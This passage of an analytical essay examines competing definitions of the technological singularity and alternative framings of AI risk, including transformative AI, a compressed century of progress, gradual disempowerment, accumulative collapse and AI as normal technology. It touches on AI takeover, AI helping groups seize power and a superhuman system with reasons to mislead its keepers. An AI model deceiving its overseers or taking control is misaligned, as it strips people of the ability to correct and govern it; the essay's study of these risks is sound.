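Defenders can reply that many useful terms have vague boundaries. Governments prepare for recessions although economists argue about when a particular one began. This reply works well for "superintelligence", because people who disagree about whether a system greatly outperforms the best human minds are disagreeing about how far along one scale it is. "Singularity", however, is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, and settling borderline cases doesn't show which meaning is intended. A writer can remove the ambiguity within a single work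 by choosing a definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which describes the confusion as regrettable but says the concept could be the most important in human history, defines the singularity as an unprecedented discontinuity triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans. Such a definition works badly between a regulator, a company and a foreign government if each has learned a different one.

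### The trilemma

Eliminativists want to drop the concept of a singularity, not just rename it. The most systematic argument for their position appeared in 2023 in the journal Philosophy & Technology. It is directed at "singularitarians", who believe that a technological singularity is likely soon and that people should act now to make it beneficial or at least harmless. Both beliefs depend on the concept. The eliminativist argues that the concept has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and that each option is bad for singularitarians.

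Taken literally, a singularity is a point where an equation breaks down, as 1/x does when x is zero. Physicists who calculate the density at the centre of a black hole end up dividing by a volume of zero. Similarly, the speed of water going down a drain is roughly a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the exact centre, which no real water reaches. Physicists take such infinities as a sign that their model has left something out. The eliminativist concludes that if the technological singularity is a point of this kind, it will appear in theory but probably never in nature.

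This is a sound argument against infinite intelligence. Physical limits would prevent it, and so would any fixed minimum time for each round of improvement, because only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite period. But the drain is a poor example for dismissing the danger. The formula fails at the centre but is roughly right over much of the basin, where the water speeds up enough to endanger an insect on the surface. A model can hold over a limited range, and planners need to know whether that range includes machines far more capable than people.

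Chalmers accepts that growth will hit physical limits but expects machines to get far beyond human levels first. The eliminativist calls his account "quasi-literal" and replies that he must mean either a real infinity, which will not happen, or a metaphor, in which case he must answer the objection to metaphorical readings.

In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is an event or phase, usually expected before the middle of this century, in which technology radically alters civilisation. The eliminativist thinks the main support for this idea is an argument from acceleration that Eden and colleagues had set out. The argument is that technical progress has long been accelerating, that there is good reason to expect this to continue for some decades, and that if it does, it will transform people's bodies, minds and societies. The evidence is mostly charts of exponential growth in transistor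 counts, computing power per dollar and memory.

The objection is that the same data fit an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a critic of singularity forecasts, plotted milestones in the growth of complexity since the early universe and could fit either an exponential or a levelling-off curve to them. The two curves would diverge only when the gaps between milestones stopped shrinking. Kurzweil insists that growth is exponential, but the curve that best fits his "Countdown to Singularity" chart is a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029. A similar analysis by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. Andrey Korotayev, who re-examined both, interprets such dates as the point at which the pace of change begins to slow. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes the singularity as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion, and calls the story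 sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Exponential growth never reaches a singular point, so the story is muddled regardless of the data.

This horn seriously weakens forecasts that rest on trend lines alone, but it weakens the concept less. If the data can't distinguish two hypotheses, both must mean something, and the levelling-off hypothesis is no better established than its rival. The eliminativist defends levelling off by appealing to a natural law of logistic growth, under which every growing thing eventually meets a limit, as a species does when it fills its niche. But the law does not specify where the limit is. Suppose that some machine ability doubles every year at first and follows an S-curve with a ceiling a thousand times above its present level. After ten years it will have grown about five-hundredfold and only just reached the midpoint of the curve. If the ceiling is instead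 twice the present level, growth is at its fastest now and will slow from here. Both curves fit the law, but a safety planner would treat them very differently.

The eliminativist has another argument that progress towards general intelligence will be slow, the "slowdown hypothesis" of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. They argue that researchers measure progress against the mental processes they know about, but will keep discovering others. Each new process will need its own research and will have to work with the rest, so the remaining work grows as researchers advance. This argument was more persuasive in 2012, when engineers usually built a separate system for each ability. Developers now train single models that pick up many abilities together, so discovering more processes need not delay general intelligence proportionately.

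A larger problem is the gap between the first two horns. The eliminativist admits that a singularitarian could replace the argument from acceleration, but finds it hard to imagine an equally influential alternative. Good's argument is an obvious candidate. It concerns what happens when machines get better than people at designing machines, and it does not depend on trends in transistor counts. The eliminativist discusses it only under the literal horn, as though its conclusion had to be infinite. Chalmers's version has a finite conclusion and a premise about proportional gains, so it avoids the first horn and is largely unaffected by the second. Critics can still challenge it, but only by disputing that premise.

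The third horn is that talk of the singularity is nonsense. This view has a precedent in fiction, where a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". The eliminativist adds Karl Popper's test, on which a theory is scientific only if people could in principle show it to be false, and concludes that claims built on an empty concept are pseudoscience. But Popper's test only separates scientific claims from other claims, and many that fail it are still meaningful. Some singularity claims also pass the test. For example, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which people will be able to check. The objection works better against the strong claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, because almost any future could be made to fit it.

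The eliminativist concludes that researchers should stop searching for the right definition and turn to real-world problems. The same article grants that machines with superhuman intelligence might still arrive, and that society can plan for advanced AI without the concept. The eliminativist therefore disagrees little with Bostrom about the word "singularity". But an argument about the word's meaning cannot settle what researchers should prioritize, because whether an intelligence explosion belongs among the real-world problems depends on how likely and how harmful it is.

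### Hanson's wider sense

One way out of the trilemma is to redefine the word, as Hanson did in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He calls a singularity "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and dizzyingly rapid change. The eliminativist compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that "glory" means a nice knockdown argument because he chooses it to. If the Big Bang, farming and factories were all singularities, the word may seem to cover any large change.

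Hanson answers much of this by dividing economic history into eras of roughly steady growth. Among hunter-gatherers, population doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles in about 15 years, some 60 times as fast again. Each transition also took less time than the old economy had needed to double, a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry. A singularity in this sense is a jump in the growth rate of that size, completed that quickly. This definition excludes most of what people call revolutions, including fire, writing, plastics and computers. Hanson notes that no single technology visibly changed the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003.

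The definition also yields a testable forecast. If the next jump resembled the last two, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives between three weeks and three months. Bostrom, who uses Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years for the underlying industrial doubling time, gets about two weeks.) If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. By this test, the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 did so too early.

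The charge of arbitrariness has more force against the earlier part of the sequence. Hanson suggests that an era of growing brains came before hunting, and perhaps an era of a growing universe before that, so the quantity that doubles changes from one era to the next. He calls these cases very speculative. Without them, the pattern has two transitions, one of which is known only from rough estimates of prehistoric population. Even where the idea is clear, the word "singularity" adds little. The eliminativist suggests that Hanson could say "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" instead, and it is hard to see what he would lose.

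A more practical difficulty for safety work is that the word "singularity" covers scenarios that call for different preparations by different ministries. For Hanson's jump, it is enough that machines do most mental tasks as well as people do and that manufacturers can copy them cheaply. The machines need not become more intelligent than people. He expects human labour to stop earning most income, and the wealth of people who own land and businesses to grow about as fast as the economy. Somebody preparing for this would work on ownership and incomes first. Somebody worried about a software explosion inside one company would want to inspect that company, and would learn little from figures on world output until it was late.

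### Planning for what nobody can foresee

The most serious objection for planners applies to Vinge's use of "singularity" to mean the limit of human prediction. If people can't foresee anything that matters about the world beyond that limit, doing nothing is as defensible as a decade of safety research.

Bostrom made this objection in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: Verticality (extremely steep progress), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability. He asked whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two came true and the third did not. He considered the question purely verbal, but he thought it was harmful to make unpredictability part of the definition because doing so "does tend to create a mental block". Unpredictability is also a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know anything about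 the world after a singularity, which goes much further than saying that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the event in a desirable direction.

If the outcome of a singularity is completely unpredictable, alarm about it is as hard to justify as efforts to make it safe. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence because nobody can know what it would do is assuming that harm is more likely than benefit, which is itself a prediction. Very cautious people might still prefer a world they know to one they don't, but that preference reflects their attitude to risk rather than a forecast. Vinge himself asked whether people could guide events so that they might survive, which makes sense only if they can partly foresee how some actions now would affect their survival later.

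Planners can resolve most of the difficulty by distinguishing what they can't foresee in detail from what they can't foresee at all. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict that Deep Blue will win, and that removing Deep Blue's queen before the game would improve the weak player's chances. Safety planners need to know which changes made beforehand would alter the outcome, and they often don't need to predict the steps leading to it.

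In 1998 Bostrom made some forecasts that he thought could hold beyond the singularity. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, we could predict parts of their behaviour using economic reasoning. Because people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would shape the world. His "track hypothesis" was that history would settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each corresponding to the values that had prevailed. People might still be unable to work out what such a world would look like, or to imagine living in it.

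Of these forecasts, the claim about values is the most useful to planners, because they can use it to decide where to work. Knowing the speed of expansion into space would not help anybody choose between two safety measures. Bostrom added that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if its creators made a serious mistake. That now sounds too relaxed, since alignment research exists because the mistake may be easy to make. But the possibility of a mistake makes the claim more useful to planners, because it means that work done beforehand can change the outcome.

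Hanson made a different argument against the opaque wall in the same collection. Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and a developed science of minds. He added that groups of people manage systems that no single member understands. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon, and he begged Vinge to disavow the phrase "completely unknowable". He and Broderick cited Sandberg's remark that such talk ends inquiry much as "It is the Will of God" does.

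Hanson shows that superhuman minds need not be permanently incomprehensible, but not that people would understand them in time. Someone would have to explain them, and a system with reasons to mislead its keepers would be an unreliable source. During a fast transition, people might be unable to learn the facts that a particular decision depends on, even if historians could later explain everything. The useful part of Vinge's idea is therefore its warning that certain forecasts may fail at certain times. Another contributor preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it makes clear that different observers reach the limit at different points. He thought most people had already reached it. A government could not use such a horizon as a deadline, but it could try to identify which of its own forecasts are about to fail.

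Harillo Pla keeps the word "singularity", though he grants that the concept has no clear definition. He objects to the habit of presenting it as either paradise or nightmare, so he arranges twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark in opposed pairs and looks for a middle option in each. For example, he places an AI that acts as a counsellor between one that rules people as a protective god and one that people enslave. He then suggests that a superintelligence might behave differently in different contexts, keeping some people as if in a zoo while ruling others as a benevolent dictator.

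This correction is useful to planners, because a safety measure might protect one population and fail another. But the account's vagueness limits its use. Two of the twelve scenarios end without a singularity, because humans destroy themselves first or abandon the technology. And if an AI may treat anyone in any way, depending on the context, almost every future fits the account. Planners could test a measure against it only if somebody first specified which contexts would lead to which treatment.

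## Other ways to describe the transition and its risks

Planners who stop using the word "singularity" still have to describe what they are preparing for. Several writers describe it by the size of the change, or by how AI could lead to harm, and leave open whether an intelligence explosion will ever happen. Their descriptions lead to different plans, and one writer may see a sign of the problem in what another recommends as a precaution.

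### Transformative AI

In 2016 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make AI risk a priority and needed a name for the kind of AI that would justify this. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside, whether it is conscious, or whether it matches people at everything. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

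Karnofsky saw that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
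- A technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs and wages is the easiest to use, because somebody could list the tasks, look up the wages and test AI systems against the list. AI systems could meet this condition before many people had lost their jobs. Applying the other two conditions still requires judging whether a transition compares with the Industrial Revolution, as the original definition does. Karnofsky himself called the detailed version "far from precise" and pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) examines four definitions of transformative AI, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes sorting transformative AI into levels.

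Most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI also imagined something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Transformative AI would have to bring about a change of roughly that size. Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser explained that the effects didn't need to have happened by then, as long as they were more or less locked in. Anyone checking the forecast in 2036 would therefore have to predict whether those effects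 were going to happen.

The definition's main limitation for safety planning is that it doesn't mention harm. A transition on this scale could cure most diseases or end in a dictatorship, so a ministry that accepted the definition would still not know what to protect people from. A foundation can still use the term for its intended purpose, which was to decide that AI deserves attention and money.

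### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, keep the idea of an intelligence explosion but focus on what it would do to the rest of the world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect that AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that governments would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. They argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment, with people either failing to align AI and losing control for good, or succeeding and having the AI solve their other problems.

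They estimate the speed with a standard model from the economics of growth, in which *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the amount of research effort:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones take more effort. The paper uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, roughly its rate over the past century, technology improves steadily by 1.25 per cent a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 per cent a year. Over a decade, effort would increase about 600-fold, equivalent to roughly one doubling a year.

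They think AI could easily exceed this. In their conservative scenario, AI systems collectively match human researchers just as training runs stop getting bigger, and AI does not speed up its own development. The systems' total research effort still grows fivefold a year, because algorithms keep improving and companies keep adding computers to run them. Over a decade, it grows ten-millionfold, enough for more than three centuries of progress at the present rate. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, despite the title. Planners who doubt Chalmers's proportionality thesis could still have to prepare for the compressed century.

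The forecast depends on how far thinking can replace laboratory work. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on theory or simulation could advance fast enough to keep the average rate of progress high, and that abundant thinking would produce far better experiments. But in a footnote they try a different model, in which extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for experiments that must run one after another. In that model, the same ten-millionfold increase makes technology advance only about thirteen times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

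"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why the pace matters by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. Three months pass between the launch of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If every process sped up equally, history would just run faster, but human thought and institutional timetables would not keep up. The paper compares this to a century in which technology advanced at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

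MacAskill and Moorhouse call the decisions that would follow the transition *grand challenges*, and AI takeover is only one of about ten. The others include new weapons, dictators with loyal automated armies, regimes that lock in their values permanently, the legal status of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and opportunities that people might waste, such as enough wealth to share widely. A country could avoid an AI takeover and still fail badly if a small group of its own people used AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably come first, since AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping people who already have some power.

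Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could reply that aligned superintelligence should deal with the rest of the list. The authors accept this for some problems, since there is little point in people searching for drugs that an AI will soon find in an afternoon. But a coup might come before superintelligence does, and its leaders would then control the superintelligence. Some solutions also have a deadline, as rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but refuse once somebody has. The authors therefore want to start preparing now by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools for negotiation and forecasting, and drafting rules for digital minds and space.

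The weakness of this framing is its breadth. A development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference between immediate extinction and an almost perfect civilisation. Nobody can measure that, so nobody can use the threshold to remove an item from the list. Some of the preparations, such as increasing the chance that responsible people are in charge, are hard to object to but also hard to carry out. A ministry with a limited budget would still have to decide whether to prioritise bioweapons over the law governing asteroids.

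### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) assumes that AI improves step by step, without an intelligence explosion, that each system does roughly what its owner asks, and that no machine plots to take power. It argues that humanity could still lose its influence permanently, and that this would be an existential catastrophe even if it took decades.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that large institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to do the work. This need has protected human interests so constantly that it is easy to overlook. If machines do the work, institutions will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will also weaken, since a strike, for example, has no force when the employer has other labour.

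Kulveit and colleagues start with the **economy**. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People earn money by producing things and spend it on what they want, so firms make things people want, such as coffee. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Workers who expect this stop training for those jobs, and employers then need AI even more. Wages may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model that the paper reproduces, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

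In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't reliably meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

**Culture** follows a similar course. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of the world's culture, an idea can spread without benefiting any person. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney is a good example of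 a pattern that machines help to preserve, but it is weaker evidence that culture can do without people, because it became famous when human users shared it.

The **state** needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and are often less accountable to their citizens. If machines also did the policing, such a government could ignore protests with few consequences. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who voted on them.

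The comparison with oil is suggestive, but it doesn't show that democracy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote in countries where the workers, police and soldiers are human, so their example doesn't show what votes alone would be worth. The Norwegian case is perhaps more useful to planners, since it suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can last.

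Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can have harmful side effects. For example, if the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, this would relieve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could keep their influence by owning shares. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

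These spillovers make it difficult to plan a response. The authors propose measuring AI's share of GDP (separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest rules that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue to support human work, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. But the authors regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up income and loses ground to less careful rivals. They admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

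### Collapse by accumulation

Other risks build up slowly before a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* hypothesis from an *accumulative* one. The decisive hypothesis is that existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

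Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes have ruined public debate, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could survive any of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments too busy at home to cooperate drift into war.

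Writers often equate this with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes gradual loss of control as a weakening of resilience that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with people losing their jobs to AI until they can't afford to live. The difference matters to anyone choosing what to monitor. Essential services fail in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account no system has to fail, and the economy may flourish as people lose control of it. A regulator who watched for blackouts and bank runs could miss disempowerment, while one who tracked the human share of decisions might not notice that every hospital relied on the same insecure software.

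Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is evidence that shocks can spread widely, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Her argument better supports what she calls accumulative catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the damage to be existential.

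She proposes a different kind of governance for each path. Decisive risks need central control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. These bodies would act when damage neared a critical threshold, but she leaves setting that threshold to later work, so they would not yet know when to intervene.

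### People who push back

Both of these gradual accounts describe a society that drifts towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this unrealistic. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adjusts. He says they include only feedback loops that make the danger worse and leave out those that could slow it, such as organised opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to walk through it.

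The charge is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They see reason for doubt because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and competition tends to remove whoever holds out. So they do consider resistance, but they assume competition usually overcomes it. Jedlička's own history of weapons gives that assumption some support, since the success of the Manhattan Project led governments and businesses to invest heavily in military science instead of holding back.

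His more original point is that people respond to expectations as well as events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over most work could provoke mass unrest or political upheaval while the technology was still far from doing so. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity*, which gives the disputed word another meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a military version, in which a country that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI may attack before that happens. Planners who waited for AI to reach a capability threshold before acting would be too late for either crisis.

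### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the assumption of a fast transition. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A commentator for the technology publisher O'Reilly presents their essay as an alternative to the belief that general AI will lead to a singularity after which everything is different.

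The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan gives an example of each in his slides for a talk based on the essay. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations adapt to it. The stages run on different timescales, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. Suppose a model gets full marks in a tax law exam. A tax office still needs a product that works with its own records, a rule about who is liable for mistakes, and a new division of work among its staff. It can learn very little from the exam result about how long those changes will take.

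Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the effects of AI will unfold over decades and that people can keep control of it through institutions much like today's. Aalborg University tells students of Danish AI policy that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so they don't plan for it. They analyse accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as problems of a technology that people are gradually adopting. They mainly recommend reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, so that society can absorb harm and recover from it.

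A 2026 LessWrong reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but even if so, that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that much of what slows diffusion is human labour, such as writing software, retraining staff and redesigning procedures, and AI could do more and more of this work. Slow diffusion would also give little protection against an intelligence explosion inside one company, which could use its own models at once, although it might delay the effects outside. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer for most of the economy, where changes in law, liability and trust take time even if software is free.

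Slow diffusion doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues either, because their argument would apply equally whether the transition took ten years or fifty. To answer it, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other claim, that people will keep control as adoption proceeds. Resilience is valuable on almost any forecast, but it only helps if somebody is still in a position to recover.

### Eight years without a takeover

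An imagined case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose AI systems can do most office tasks in tests by the second year, and companies sell reliable products based on them by the fourth. By the eighth year, AI does most of the world's office work and advises every ministry. The systems do what their users ask, elections take place on time and the economy grows.

| Framing | How harm comes about | What counts as failure | Main plan | First alarm in the scenario |
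|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Left open | Left open | Fund work on AI's likely effects and risks | Year two, if the tasks earned over half of world wages in 2016 |
| A century in a decade | Decisions come faster than institutions can handle them | Bad decisions that are hard to reverse | Prepare institutions and AI tools beforehand | Before year two, as AI approaches the level of human researchers |
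| Gradual disempowerment | Economy, culture and state stop needing people | People permanently lose their influence | Measure human influence and protect it | About year four, when firms can no longer afford to refuse AI |
| Accumulative risk | Small disruptions weaken connected systems | A shock causes permanent collapse | Monitor sectors and share the data | Whenever vital services come to share the same weaknesses |
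| Normal technology | Accidents, misuse, arms races and misalignment | Damage that society can't absorb | Resilience and less uncertainty | None from the tests in year two; after that, adoption is surprisingly fast |

This scenario would probably fail Karnofsky's test for jobs, because office workers are a minority of the world's workforce, but it might pass his test for wages, because they earn more than most. Even if it passed, that would indicate only a very large change. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, the decisive fact is that research is largely office work. AI that can do most office work can probably do much of an AI company's work, so they would expect the acceleration to begin before ordinary offices had adopted the AI.

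Kasirzadeh's framing can't be used to predict when trouble would start, because the scenario doesn't specify how the systems are connected. For example, eight ministries that use eight independent advisers have different weaknesses from eight that all rent the same one. Jedlička might expect trouble as early as the second year, when office workers read the test results and start to vote based on them.

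The fifth case is unusual because the scenario is evidence against the framing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, so if AI did most office work after eight years, their forecast of the pace would be wrong. Their claim about control could still be right, since people in the scenario have not lost control of any individual system.

The sharpest conflict is over AI advice to governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think officials will need good AI advice to keep up, and one of their six preparations is to remove the bureaucratic obstacles to it. Kulveit and colleagues would treat the same advice as a sign that politicians were losing the ability to decide for themselves. A government can't follow both recommendations in full. It could perhaps compromise by using AI to supply forecasts and check arguments while keeping enough trained officials to work without it, although keeping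 them would seem an unnecessary expense as long as nothing went wrong.

### Where the vagueness went

The newer terms are also vague, but in different ways. "Transformative", like "superintelligence", is vague mainly about size, and the wage test makes it less vague.

"Normal" is more likely to confuse, because most readers won't expect it to cover anything as disruptive as electricity. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell admires the label but predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The same outcome could also be both "normal" and "transformative". If AI changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution, but over sixty years and with people in charge throughout, Karnofsky could call it transformative and Narayanan and Kapoor could call it normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's real disagreement with the other writers is about pace and control, which can be described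 without either word.

"Disempowered" is the hardest of the three. Kulveit and colleagues use it to mean being unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Much depends on what counts as "meaningfully", because most individuals already have almost no influence over their government. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity as a whole, but they admit that there is often no outside standard for measuring how well an institution serves people. They leave it to future research to find the point at which human influence becomes critically weak.

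Planners can test for part of the definition before it is complete. A ministry could switch off its AI advisers for a few weeks each year and record which decisions its staff could no longer make or explain. If the list grew each year, the ministry would have found a loss of human influence before it became permanent, and the officials who still remembered how to do the work could train others.

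## Can a singularity be defined and measured?

In the literal sense of "singularity", a quantity goes to infinity on a finite date. This sense is dismissed as unphysical in the trilemma, but it is the only one with an exact definition. If its mathematics distinguished dangerous growth from manageable growth, planners could use it as a warning sign even though the quantity would never reach infinity. Ord's analysis of August 2026 examines which kinds of growth the mathematics does distinguish.

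### Growth that reaches infinity

Many models of AI improving AI start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the capability of AI systems, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* expresses how strongly present capability feeds further improvement. (It is not the *r* that Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research effort.)

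Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year. Capability then initially grows at 10 per cent a year in every case, and its later growth depends only on the exponent.

| *r* | Solution | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1*t* (a straight line) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| ½ | (1 + 0.05*t*)² (quadratic) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^(0.1*t*) (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
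| 2 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1*t*) (hyperbolic) | 2 | 10 | Infinite |

The last row, where *r* is 2, is easiest to understand by looking at 1/*A*. The equation makes 1/*A* fall at a steady rate, here by 0.1 each year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero in year 10, when *A* becomes infinite.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that every exponent above 1 produces such a date, but that the date moves further into the future as the exponent falls towards 1. With the starting values in the table and an exponent of 1.01, capability becomes infinite after 1,000 years. After the first century, it is only about 1.7 times what exponential growth would have produced, a difference that real measurements of AI progress over that century would probably not detect.

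The exponent can be derived from the economic growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, in which λ describes how much extra researchers help and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and *A* measures how efficiently they run. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord points out that this models an explosion in AI labour, since the number of researchers grows but they don't get any cleverer.

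Nothing obliges growth to follow a power of *A*, however. To find out whether a singularity occurs under any other rule, call the speed of growth at each level *f*(*A*). Climbing a small step d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), and adding up all the steps gives the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, and growth never stops on the way, there is a singularity at time *t*\*. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. For the hyperbolic case in the table, the total is ten years.

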